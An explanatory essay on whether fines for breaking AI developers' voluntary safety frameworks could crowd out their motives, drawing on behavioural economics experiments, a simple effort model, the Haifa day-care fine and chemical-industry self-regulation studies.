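# Do penalties weaken AI developers' voluntary safety commitments?

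## How a penalty could weaken a promise

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about safety that a company was not legally required to make. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many such promises since 2023, and lawmakers have begun to set penalties for failing to follow the practices those promises describe. The penalties are meant to make companies keep their promises more reliably by making it costly to break them. But some economists and psychologists have found that outside incentives can displace the motives that led a person to behave well unprompted, so a fine can reduce the behaviour it was meant to encourage. Most of the evidence concerns individuals (blood donors, students in laboratories, villagers sharing a natural resource), so it may not carry over to companies.

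Developers usually make their promises in a safety framework, a published document saying how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A typical framework names the capabilities that would worry the company, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, along with the tests for detecting them and the safeguards that would follow. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists plans for oversight and periodic revision as other shared elements. The frameworks still differ a good deal. Nvidia's and Cohere's emphasise domain-specific risks, while xAI's and Magic's rely on quantitative benchmarks. It is hard to establish from outside why each company wrote one. Some founders and staff believed that their products might cause a catastrophe. A published policy could also reassure customers and recruits,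 and it gave legislators either a reason to delay legislation or a draft to copy.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, allows fines against large developers that break their own safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The state opened a registration portal under the act on 10 November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois modeled its own law on both acts. The governor signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect in 2027 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

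*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains the logic of the California law. The state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it lets government bodies check the claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point and says it holds developers to safety commitments. Both arguments assume that the commitments will keep some value once the law backs them.

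### Four ways to hold a developer to its word

A regulator, or a court at a government's request, can impose a **fine** when a company breaks a legal duty, even if nobody was hurt. **Liability** works through private or public lawsuits after harm. An injured party sues, a court decides who was at fault, and the company pays damages that the law doesn't set in advance. A law can include one without the other. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that California's legislators traded away liability provisions before passing SB 53.

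A company binds itself with a **voluntary framework** before anything has gone wrong, and it can usually rewrite the terms. **Reputational sanctions** come from the public, customers, staff or peers when bad conduct becomes known, and they have no set amounts. In practice these instruments overlap. News coverage of a fine can also damage a company's reputation, and a plaintiff's lawyer can quote a voluntary framework.

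A company's incentives depend on the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught and made to pay it. A $1 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of enforcement is an expected penalty of $100,000. Even if a company were sure to pay the full $1 million, that would be 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue at New York's $500 million threshold. Realistic penalties are therefore small, which is when the theory of crowding out gives most cause for concern.

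### From blood donors to public image

Crowding out occurs when an outside incentive weakens a person's or firm's own motive to act well. The modern debate goes back to Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, who argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood would undermine the values that lead people to give it. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, concede that Titmuss had no serious empirical evidence. Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow, leading economists who reviewed the book, could not see why a higher price should reduce the supply of blood.

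Later tests have supported Titmuss more than Solow and Arrow did, but only partly. In a field experiment reported in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (Mellström and Johannesson, 2005), offering payment cut the supply of donors by almost half among women and had no significant effect among men. Letting people give the money to charity eliminated the drop. But Macis and two colleagues reviewed larger field studies of actual donations and found that rewards raised donations without making the blood less safe. They attributed the older, more negative findings to surveys and hypothetical questions. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* describes a similar shift in the wider literature, from early studies that often found crowding out to later ones that find incentives succeed in many cases. Crowding out therefore occurs in some settings, but a prediction that it will occur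 in a new one needs a supporting argument.

Part of that argument comes from the economist Bruno Frey, who widened Titmuss's claim into what he called motivation crowding theory. Regulations backed by sanctions can crowd out people's motives just as payments can, but outside interventions can also strengthen motives ("crowding in"). People may care more if they see an intervention as supportive, but they care less if they see it as controlling, because they feel that the decision is no longer theirs or that nobody credits them with having cared. A penalty still disciplines people, so their total effort falls only when the loss of motivation outweighs that effect.

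*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) argues that incentives can discourage good deeds by changing what observers infer from them. In its model, people do good deeds from a mix of intrinsic, material and reputational motives, but observers see only the deed. When people are rewarded for acting or punished for not acting, observers cannot tell whether someone acted out of conviction. They admire the deed less, which gives people less reason to do it, and the drop can be sharp as soon as any incentive is introduced.

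This version fits companies fairly well because it doesn't depend on feelings. A developer that runs unusually thorough safety tests when no law demands them gives customers and recruits some evidence about its character. When the law demands the tests, the same work may look like compliance. But Bénabou and Tirole argue that legal and social sanctions weaken each other only when people mainly want to distinguish themselves, and reinforce each other when people mainly want to avoid stigma. A company that markets itself as the careful one could therefore lose some of that distinction under a general mandate, while a laggard's conduct may look worse than before.

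*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) surveyed fifty economic experiments and found crowding out more often than crowding in. It distinguishes two forms of crowding, which Hwang and Bowles also describe in *Optimal Incentives*. Categorical crowding depends only on whether an incentive is present, while marginal crowding depends on how large it is.

One experiment in the survey shows both. Irlenbusch and Ruchala had 192 German students contribute to a common project in which a purely self-interested player would have put in 25 units. With no bonus, the students averaged 37. A small bonus for the highest contributor made no significant difference. A large bonus raised the average to 53, barely above the 50 that self-interest alone would then have produced. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes calculate that the mere presence of a bonus removed 21 per cent of the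 students' extra generosity, and that each additional unit of bonus had 26 per cent less effect than it would have had without crowding.

### A small model of safety effort

Suppose a firm chooses how much safety effort, e, to make. Each unit is worth v to the firm for its own sake and r for the reputation it brings. If there is a penalty regime, each unit also saves the firm s, the expected penalty per unit of shortfall. Total cost is ce²/2, where c is a cost factor, so every further unit costs more than the last. The firm adds effort until the next unit costs exactly what it is worth. With no penalty, that gives

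e = (v + r)/c.

A penalty adds s to the top of the fraction, but crowding takes something away. Let λ be the share of the firm's own motive that vanishes as soon as any penalty exists (categorical crowding), and μ the share of the penalty's force that marginal crowding cancels. Then, for any s above zero,

e = [v(1 − λ) + r + (1 − μ)s]/c.

This model adapts and simplifies the one in Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, in which citizens receive a subsidy for contributing to a public good. The reputation term allows for Bénabou and Tirole's point about image.

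Take v = 6, r = 2 and c = 1. The numbers are illustrative and come from no measurement of any company.

| Expected penalty s | Effort with no crowding | Effort if λ = 0.5 and μ = 0 | Effort if λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 13 | 10 | 8 |

Look at the column with only categorical crowding. Effort is 8 with no penalty and 6 with a penalty of 1. It gets back to 8 at a penalty of 3 and reaches 10 at a penalty of 5. To find the break-even point in general, set effort with the penalty equal to effort without it:

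v(1 − λ) + r + (1 − μ)s = v + r.

Reputation drops out, and so does the cost factor, which divides both sides. What remains is

s = λv/(1 − μ).

With these numbers the break-even penalty is 3, or 5 if marginal crowding also cancels 40 per cent of the penalty's force. Any smaller penalty leaves the firm making less effort than it would with no penalty. A token fine reduces effort the most, from 8 to about 5, because it halves the firm's existing motive and adds almost no incentive to replace it. If μ reaches 1, so that marginal crowding cancels all of the penalty's force, no penalty is large enough to make up the loss.

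The break-even point rises with v, so a uniform fine can have opposite effects on different firms. With λ still at 0.5, μ at zero and the penalty at 3, a firm with little motive of its own (v = 2) raises its effort from 4 units to 6, while a conscientious one (v = 10) lowers its effort from 12 to 10. In several experiments that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite, crowding effects were also larger among people who started with stronger values. A legislator may be right to accept that trade-off if the less motivated firm is the most likely to cause a disaster.

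The calculation above holds the reputational benefit, r, fixed, but if Bénabou and Tirole are right, the penalty may also lower r by making safety work less impressive. If r falls from 2 to 1, the break-even penalty rises from 3 to 4.

Legislators need not respond to crowding by avoiding penalties or keeping them low. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reject that inference, which they trace to Titmuss and the literature after him. If a penalty is less effective than expected, a government may drop it, but it may also raise it. In the table, a government with a penalty of 1 can improve matters by moving to either zero or 5, but only the larger penalty leaves the firm doing more than it did at the start. Crowding can also occur when effort rises. An inspector who saw effort climb from 8 to 10 would correctly conclude that the penalty had worked, but couldn't tell that effort would have reached 13 without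 crowding.

### When a fine strengthens the motive

The algebra also allows λ to be negative. In an experiment by Cardenas, rural Colombians played a game about overusing a shared resource much like their own. With no fine, they took 44 per cent less than purely self-interested players would have taken. With a small fine, they took 55 per cent less than self-interested players facing the same fine would have taken. That corresponds to a λ of about −0.25. The fine seems to have made the villagers more mindful of one another. Raising the fine further changed almost nothing.

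The effect of a penalty seems to depend more on who imposes it, and for what apparent purpose, than on the fact that money changes hands. In an experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach, students acting as investors entrusted money to a partner, named the sum they wanted back, and could threaten a fine for returning less. Among investors who demanded most of the joint gains, those who chose not to threaten the fine got back 60 per cent of what the partner could have kept, and those who threatened it got 22 per cent. When the demand left the partner at least half of the gains, the threat made no significant difference. Fines for late parents at day-care centres in Haifa made lateness more common, but a small Irish tax on plastic bags in 2002 cut the use of bags by 94 per cent in two weeks. The Irish government had run a large publicity campaign before the tax, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think the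 campaign explains much of the result.

For AI law, this suggests that a fine for hiding a dangerous incident, introduced after a public argument about why incidents matter, is less likely to backfire than a fine for a paperwork error. This conclusion deserves only moderate confidence because it extrapolates from games among students and a tax on shoppers.

### Promising less and reporting less

Crowding out is a claim about motives, but a company whose motives have not changed may still respond to a penalty in ways that look like crowding out to an outsider.

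One is promise dilution: making fewer, weaker or vaguer promises because broken promises can be punished. Suppose a developer promises 10 units of safety work and does 8. If the law charges 3 for each unit by which a company misses its own promise, the developer owes 6. It can get the bill to zero by doing 2 more units of work, and it can also get there by rewriting the promise to say 8. The rewrite costs an afternoon of a lawyer's time. (Some dilution is harmless, since a promise that nobody intended to keep was misleading in the first place. The loss comes when ambitious but achievable goals disappear from public view.)

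Concealment means recording or reporting fewer problems because what is reported can be punished. Regulators often depend on the company to report an incident, so the company partly controls its chance of getting caught. The earlier firm with λ = 0.5 makes 10 units of effort when its expected penalty, s, is 5. If it halves the chance of detection by writing less down, s falls to 2.5 and effort to 7.5, below the 8 it made with no penalty. Its engineers also lose records they might have needed to fix the fault.

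Crowding out, dilution and concealment call for different remedies. A larger fine can more than offset the motive lost to crowding out, but it also gives firms more reason to dilute commitments and conceal incidents. Rules on what a framework must contain limit dilution. Protection for honest reports limits concealment but doesn't restore a lost motive. Each response can also be detected differently. Dilution shows up in the documents, though practice may stay the same. Concealment reduces the number of reported incidents without reducing accidents. Crowding out should be clearest in safety work that exceeds what the law requires, because no penalty ever enforced that work.

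### What a motive is in a company

A company has no conscience for a fine to displace, so v has to stand for something more concrete.

A developer's motivation to keep its safety commitments comes partly from its founders' beliefs. Someone who started a company out of fear that AI could kill a great many people probably won't fear it less because of a $1 million fine. Staff norms seem more fragile. In a letter quoted by Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, the economist Thomas Schelling recalled that White House staff in the early 1950s readily came in for Saturday meetings because they felt the work was important. When the President ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, the meetings virtually disappeared. A safety team that comes to see its tests as a legal chore might change in the same way. But Schelling's colleagues received the money themselves, whereas a fine on a developer falls on its shareholders,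 and an engineer may barely notice it.

A penalty could also weaken a promise more slowly, by changing the values that new staff pick up. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes present a model, developed by Hwang and Bowles, in which people adopt values partly by copying those that seem common around them. In this model, incentives make generous acts look self-interested, so people underestimate how many others are generous. For example, if half of a company's staff care about safety but their colleagues attribute some of their safety work to legal compliance, newcomers may think only 40 per cent care, and become less likely to care themselves. Evidence is split on whether such effects last. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation (2024)* reports eight laboratory experiments in which cooperation stayed lower even after the incentives ended. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation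 behavior*, a meta-analysis covering 2,894 real resource users, finds no such lasting effect on average.

A penalty may instead strengthen a promise by giving the safety team more bargaining power. Most arguments about safety inside a company are about time and computing power, and a safety team that can point to a legal duty is in a stronger position against colleagues who want to ship. The penalty then raises v for the company as a whole without changing any individual's values. But it could also shift influence from the safety team to the legal department, which would have reason to advocate dilution and concealment because it wants to avoid findings of breach.

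There is little direct evidence on organisations. Frey and Jegen, who otherwise defend crowding theory, say in a footnote that it would be unsurprising to find no relevant crowding effect in a competitive environment, such as among firms. They expect successful firms to learn, by intuition or from bad experience, to use outside motivators supportively, though crowding may still play a part when firms fail. But that reasoning concerns how a firm treats its own workers, and a developer cannot choose how a regulator treats it. The closest case in Bowles and Polanía-Reyes is hospitals. Fines intended to shorten hospital stays in Norway lengthened them, while a policy in England that appealed to managers' pride and shame succeeded. The comparison is limited because hospitals face less competition than AI developers do.

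Another difficulty is that an outsider can observe effort (e) but not motivation (v), so better data on effort alone would not show why effort fell. In the worked example, a penalty of 1 cut effort from 8 to 6. Effort would fall by the same amount with no penalty and unchanged motives if a race with competitors raised the cost factor c from 1 to 1.33, because each week of testing would mean losing a week's lead. If a developer cuts its safety work in the year a fine takes effect, while its rivals are speeding up, the penalty and the race would explain the cut equally well.

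## A fine for late parents at Israeli day-care centres

Researchers can separate a penalty's effect from other changes happening at the same time by fining some people and not others. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, did this at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon. When a parent was late, a teacher had to stay with the child, and the parents' contract specified no consequence. Parents rarely came after half past four.

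For the first four weeks, research assistants only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres put up a notice that parents would pay 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. The monthly day-care fee was 1,400 shekels, so one fine added 0.7 per cent to the bill. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The fines went to the owner, and the teacher who stayed late got nothing extra. The other four centres introduced no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and the assistants kept counting for another four weeks.

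The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the paper's weekly counts.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after its removal | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at all six centres. With about 34 children in each, late pick-ups went from roughly one in twenty to one in nine, so most parents still came on time. Lateness did not fall in the four weeks after the fine ended. That is a short time for punctuality to recover, but parents had taken only about that long to change their habits after the fine began.

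### Which explanation is crowding out?

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and concede that they cannot refute either of them. Only one is crowding out.

In the information explanation, parents are entirely selfish. Before the fine, they didn't know whether a manager would ignore repeated lateness or expel the child, so they were careful. When she announced a small fine, they concluded that this was the worst she would do. They tested the idea for a few weeks, met no further reaction and came late as often as suited them. Suppose a parent had guessed that each late arrival carried a 1-in-200 chance of expulsion, and that finding another centre would cost the equivalent of 4,000 shekels. The expected penalty was then 20 shekels, and the announcement of the fine cut it to 10. In the effort model, s fell and v played no part. This also accounts for the last four weeks, since parents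 could not unlearn what they had found out about the manager.

In the purchase explanation, the fine did crowd out a motive. Parents had regarded the teacher's extra time as a kindness and felt that they shouldn't take advantage of it. Once it had a price, they could buy as much as they liked without guilt. The last four weeks are harder to explain this way, because the teacher's time was free again and the old restraint should have returned. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest a further social norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and admit that it may look inelegant to need three norms to explain three facts.

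Another of their experiments gives some support to the purchase explanation. They paid people 60 shekels to attempt 50 IQ test questions, and promised some of them an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer. That group did worse than people who had heard nothing about extra money. The participants had no manager whose leniency they could discover, so the tiny payment probably changed how they saw the task.

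The two explanations lead to different advice. If parents had learned that nothing worse than the fine would follow, a credible threat of something worse should have made them punctual again. If they had stopped feeling guilty, the manager needed either a fine large enough to deter them as much as guilt had or some way of reminding them that the teacher wanted to go home.

### Repeating the experiment

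The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2005), in *Discussion of 'BEHAVIORAL ECONOMICS'*, doubted that the experiment had gone as described. In passages that the economics site Econlib quotes, he complained that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records and that he could not get permission to talk to the teachers.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment with some changes that Rubinstein had suggested. The managers agreed to let Rubinstein call them. The study lasted 18 weeks and covered six centres with the same 10-shekel fine and four without. Lateness rose at the fined centres and rose further after the fine ended, while it stayed flat at the others.

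The new study also recorded each family's lateness, and the increase was largest among families that had often been late before the fine. This fits poorly with the purchase explanation, because if crowding out is stronger in people with stronger values, as several laboratory experiments have found, the punctual families should have changed most. But the often-late families may have had the longest commutes, and so the most use for extra time once they no longer felt guilty. A family that never needed to be late would not change under either explanation.

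Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, got the opposite result with a different method. They described the day-care situation to people recruited through MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them how they would behave. Each respondent faced one of two fines or a measure that appealed to social norms. They also asked how much various reasons mattered to the decision, so they could look for crowding out directly instead of inferring it from lateness. In a second survey, they asked about reporting income for tax, because Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested that a crackdown on tax evasion might also have unexpected effects.

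In both surveys, fines reduced the misconduct that respondents said they would commit, and the effect disappeared once the fines ended. Metcalf and colleagues found very little sign that fines made social or moral reasons matter less, although respondents did react to the appeals to social norms. The answers didn't fit the information explanation either.

A survey of this kind measures what people expect a fine to do to them, and most people expect fines to deter. Someone who has never kept a real teacher waiting may not know how paying a fine for it would feel. Hypothetical questions don't reliably err in one direction, though, since they seem to have exaggerated crowding out in research on blood donation. The Haifa result has now occurred twice, but both times with the same researchers, fine and kind of centre. The surveys are mainly evidence against assuming that fines usually have this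 effect.

### When fines backfire

A French town also fined late parents, and lateness fell. In *La construction d'une sanction* (2014), Deschamps and Pénin studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that runs 32 leisure centres for schoolchildren. From January 2013, late parents paid between €1 and €10 per quarter-hour depending on their income, with some leniency for a single short delay. The town also warned that it might exclude the children of persistent latecomers. Late pick-ups fell by about 40 per cent, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 2012 figure is extrapolated from the 11 centres with complete records and the study had no control group. Between the first five months of 2012 and the same months of 2013, late pick-ups rose at three of those 11 centres, more than doubling at one.

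Deschamps and Pénin credit the penalty's design, a year of consultation with a working group that included parents, and the town's explanation of the penalty. The mayor told the council about a parent who had gone shopping before arriving an hour late, and said that the centres' directors had family lives too. The only reason the Haifa notice gave was that some parents had been coming late. Asnières made all its changes at once, so we can't tell from its results which one mattered. Much of the effect may have come from the threat of exclusion, which the town had not yet carried out, because it left parents unsure how bad the consequences could get.

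Bowles and Polanía-Reyes collect several laboratory experiments that vary these conditions one at a time. Tyran and Feld had 102 Swiss students contribute to a common fund. A mild fine that the experimenters imposed had no significant effect on contributions, but compliance was much better when the students had adopted the fine by referendum. This may be because a vote shows each player that the others disapprove of free riding, while an experimenter's rule does not.

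A moral message can matter as much as the money. Vertova and Galbiati told some of their 210 Italian students that they had a non-binding obligation to contribute a certain amount. This raised contributions, and adding a weak incentive raised them further. A stronger incentive without a stated obligation had no effect.

Signs of distrust have the opposite effect. In Fehr and Rockenbach's game, investors could threaten to fine a partner for returning too little. Only a third gave up the threat, and they earned 50 per cent more than those who used it. Most investors therefore chose the less profitable option, which is some reason to doubt that legislators will sense when a fine is unwelcome.

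Small incentives risk backfiring, but size alone doesn't determine their effect. In an experiment by Heyman and Ariely, people were less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing, and more willing for a moderate one. But when López and colleagues fined Colombian fishermen for not contributing to a common fund, contributions rose by about as much under a low fine as under a high one. The fine seems to have worked by reminding the fishermen of what the group needed.

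Bowles and Polanía-Reyes count 31 per cent of their fifty studies as showing crowding in. The most common explanation for crowding out, which fits 49 per cent of the studies, is that the incentive made people see the situation as one for looking after themselves. In 29 per cent, people may have thought less of whoever set the incentive, and in 25 per cent they may have resented being controlled. Some studies fit more than one explanation. These percentages don't measure the chance that a new fine will backfire. The experiments were mostly games about sharing and cooperation, where people had a social motive to lose, and crowding out often meant only that an incentive achieved less than it could have. *Fee vs Fine*, a working paper that compares penalties paid in advance with those paid afterwards, still describes research findings on penalties and prosocial behaviour as inconclusive.

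### From parents to AI developers

Relative to income, the Haifa fine was roughly similar to those AI developers face. It was about 0.015 per cent of an average Israeli annual salary, the same share as a $1 million fine for a company with annual revenue of $6.7 billion. But a company gains much more by breaking the rule. A late parent gained a few minutes, while a developer that skips a safety test might gain weeks on a competitor. A fine that is trivial beside that gain could still hurt the developer through publicity, which the parents didn't have to worry about. The parents also knew that the centre would catch them every time, whereas a developer often has reason to hope that nobody will notice.

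The information explanation could be either weaker or stronger for AI developers than for parents, because developers have professional compliance staff. Parents read a notice on a board and quickly drew a conclusion about what else might happen. A developer's lawyers would know that a first fine could be followed by worse, because a legislature can raise the maximum and injured people can sue. But lawyers are also good at working out the most that a company can lose. If executives had feared an open-ended political reaction to breaking a safety promise, a published maximum might reassure them that the loss would be manageable.

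Much then depends on whether the company sees the fine as the worst that can happen or as a first step. Repeated dealings with a regulator make the second view more likely, but only if the regulator can respond to continued violations with something harsher. The Haifa parents dealt with the same centre every working day, but it never imposed anything harsher than the fine.

Competition is probably the best reason to expect companies to react better than the parents did. A careful developer can lose customers to a careless one, whereas no parent lost anything by being punctual while others were late. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a game in which Rodriguez-Sickert and colleagues let some groups of rural Colombians accept or reject a fine for overusing a shared resource. In groups that rejected it, cooperation started high and slowly declined. Cooperation lasted where a fine was in force,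 even a low one, because players who wanted to cooperate no longer had to punish cheats by cheating themselves. A developer that would keep its safety promises if its rivals kept theirs is in a similar position, and a fine that applies to all of them could protect its motive to keep them.

The purchase explanation requires people who can feel guilty, and in a company those are the researchers and managers. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes mention a case involving people more like them than late parents are. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as in the previous year. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and over the following year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Many had apparently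 been coming to work injured or unwell, and stopped doing so. This is an anecdote from a labour dispute, with no control group, but it concerns professionals with a strong sense of public duty.

The Boston rule affected each firefighter's own pay. Researchers at a developer might react similarly if the company passed the pressure of a fine down to them, for example by treating every worrying test result as a legal liability and asking who caused it. A manager might find it easier to approve a rushed launch if paying the fine seems to settle the matter, as the 10-shekel fine may have done for the parents. How much this happens depends on the company's internal rules at least as much as on the law.

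## American factories' environmental promises, with and without sanctions

Factories are a closer match for AI developers than parents or firefighters, who decide for themselves whether to turn up on time. A factory's conduct depends on equipment, budgets and several layers of management. American law requires large factories to report much of what they release into the air and water, so researchers can compare companies' promises with their emissions over many years.

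### A pledge with no penalty

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies, so a careful firm could suffer for a competitor's accident.

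The industry responded with Responsible Care, a code of conduct on safety and pollution. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the code began in the mid-1980s, and the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted a version by 2000. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

The American programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but no emissions targets. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a firm could have met it with a trivial change, such as using less office paper. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade. One board member called the approach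 a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. AI developers' first pledges carried no penalty.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that factories report themselves, to study 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its reported emissions were above or below the prediction.

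Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, and so were firms that polluted more than their size and business would predict. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on the pollution score, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes.

But if dirtier firms tend to join, that may explain members' slow progress. King and Lenox therefore also compared each firm with itself, before and after it joined or left. This comparison put the gap at 0.070 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. It relied on firms that changed their membership, and few did. The sample had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. This is reasonable evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up members' progress, but only weak evidence that it slowed their progress.

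Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. They also say membership can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes firms look alike to outsiders who can't measure their performance. In the effort model, this means a firm received its reputational benefit, r, for joining, whether or not it made any further effort. Each firm also has some reason to leave the work to others, because much of the harm from failed self-regulation falls on the industry as a whole (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*).

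### Who joins, and what joining does

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised the earlier study for its small number of switchers and for its data. King and Lenox had estimated plant size in some years from a production ratio that companies reported inconsistently. If a plant's output had fallen by a fifth, the company might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

Their own study followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. To account for self-selection, they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant in question. Suppose local politicians in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow now has to do some of the work that Responsible Care requires, so joining requires less extra work, and all its plants become more likely to be members. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so if those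 emissions change, membership is the likely cause.

A simple comparison put members' pollution per employee about 20 per cent above that of non-members. After the correction, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent and was not statistically distinguishable from zero (the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase). Most of the raw difference therefore came from which firms joined. In the version published in 2013, which used a larger sample of 3,278 plants, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year. The estimates differ too much between versions to be a good guide to the size of the harm, but neither version found an average improvement.

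The method assumes that Dow's plants do not affect one another. If engineers in New Jersey passed on what they had learned, Louisiana would get cleaner for reasons unconnected with the pledge, and the method would overstate the benefit of Responsible Care. If Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting pollution to Responsible Care. The paper's statistical checks did not reject this assumption, but such checks can miss a problem that affects all the comparisons in the same way.

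The programme may have done more for safety than for pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found a more favourable result. This difference makes some sense, because a company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes, while neighbours breathe most of its routine emissions. Economists are also divided on voluntary pollution programmes in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some who consider them quite effective and others who consider them useless or counterproductive.

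By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required independent certification of every participant, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* examines how this affected accidents. All the pollution results above predate that requirement, so they describe a promise that no outsider had to check. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes tend to combine impartial checks with an outside force that disciplines members, such as campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

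No specific penalty backed the Responsible Care promises, and they did little or nothing to reduce pollution. This counts against the view that promises work best when governments leave them alone, but neither study tested what would have happened if a penalty had backed the same promises. The nearest evidence on that question comes from factories that dealt with a regulator directly.

### Promising to police oneself

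Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) audit policy has let a company escape the punitive part of a fine if it finds its own violation through systematic checks, reports it promptly, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation without systematic checks can have that part reduced by 75 per cent. In either case, the agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule. A factory that uses the policy presents itself as policing its own conduct, which is easy to claim and hard for an outsider to check.

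Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when environmental commitments actually improve compliance. They sampled American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions, and if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

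The finding about threats is the closest this evidence comes to showing crowding out. Short and Toffel ask how different enforcement tools can foster or undermine a company's "normative motivations", meaning its sense that it ought to comply. A manager who volunteered to audit the plant may feel some ownership of the project, while one who agreed because the agency was threatening the company may do the minimum.

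Selection could produce the same pattern without any change in motives. Suppose 20 factories in an industry would pledge unprompted, and 16 of them would keep the pledge. The agency then threatens the industry, and 30 reluctant factories also pledge, of which 6 follow through. The follow-through rate falls from 80 to 44 per cent (22 of 50), even though the first 20 factories behave as they would have without the threat and six more clean up.

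The agency's choice of targets could add to the effect. Regulators have more reason to threaten companies they distrust, and Short and Toffel found that companies with bad records follow through less often. Adjusting for past violations helps, but it can't capture everything a regulator knows about a plant's managers. To separate the explanations cleanly, the agency would have to choose at random which facilities to threaten, much as some workplace-safety agencies choose sites to inspect.

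The surveillance result is harder to explain this way. If regulators inspect most often where they expect trouble, heavily inspected facilities should keep their commitments less often than others, even if inspections do some good. Short and Toffel found that they kept them more often. Regulators' surveillance of competitors may also matter, because a plant manager can defend an audit budget more easily if competitors have to spend the money too.

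Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on companies' own motives but cannot replace ordinary deterrence. Their results support this, because the factories with poor compliance records, which a regulator would most like to reform, were the least likely to keep their promises.

### One mill's fine and its neighbours

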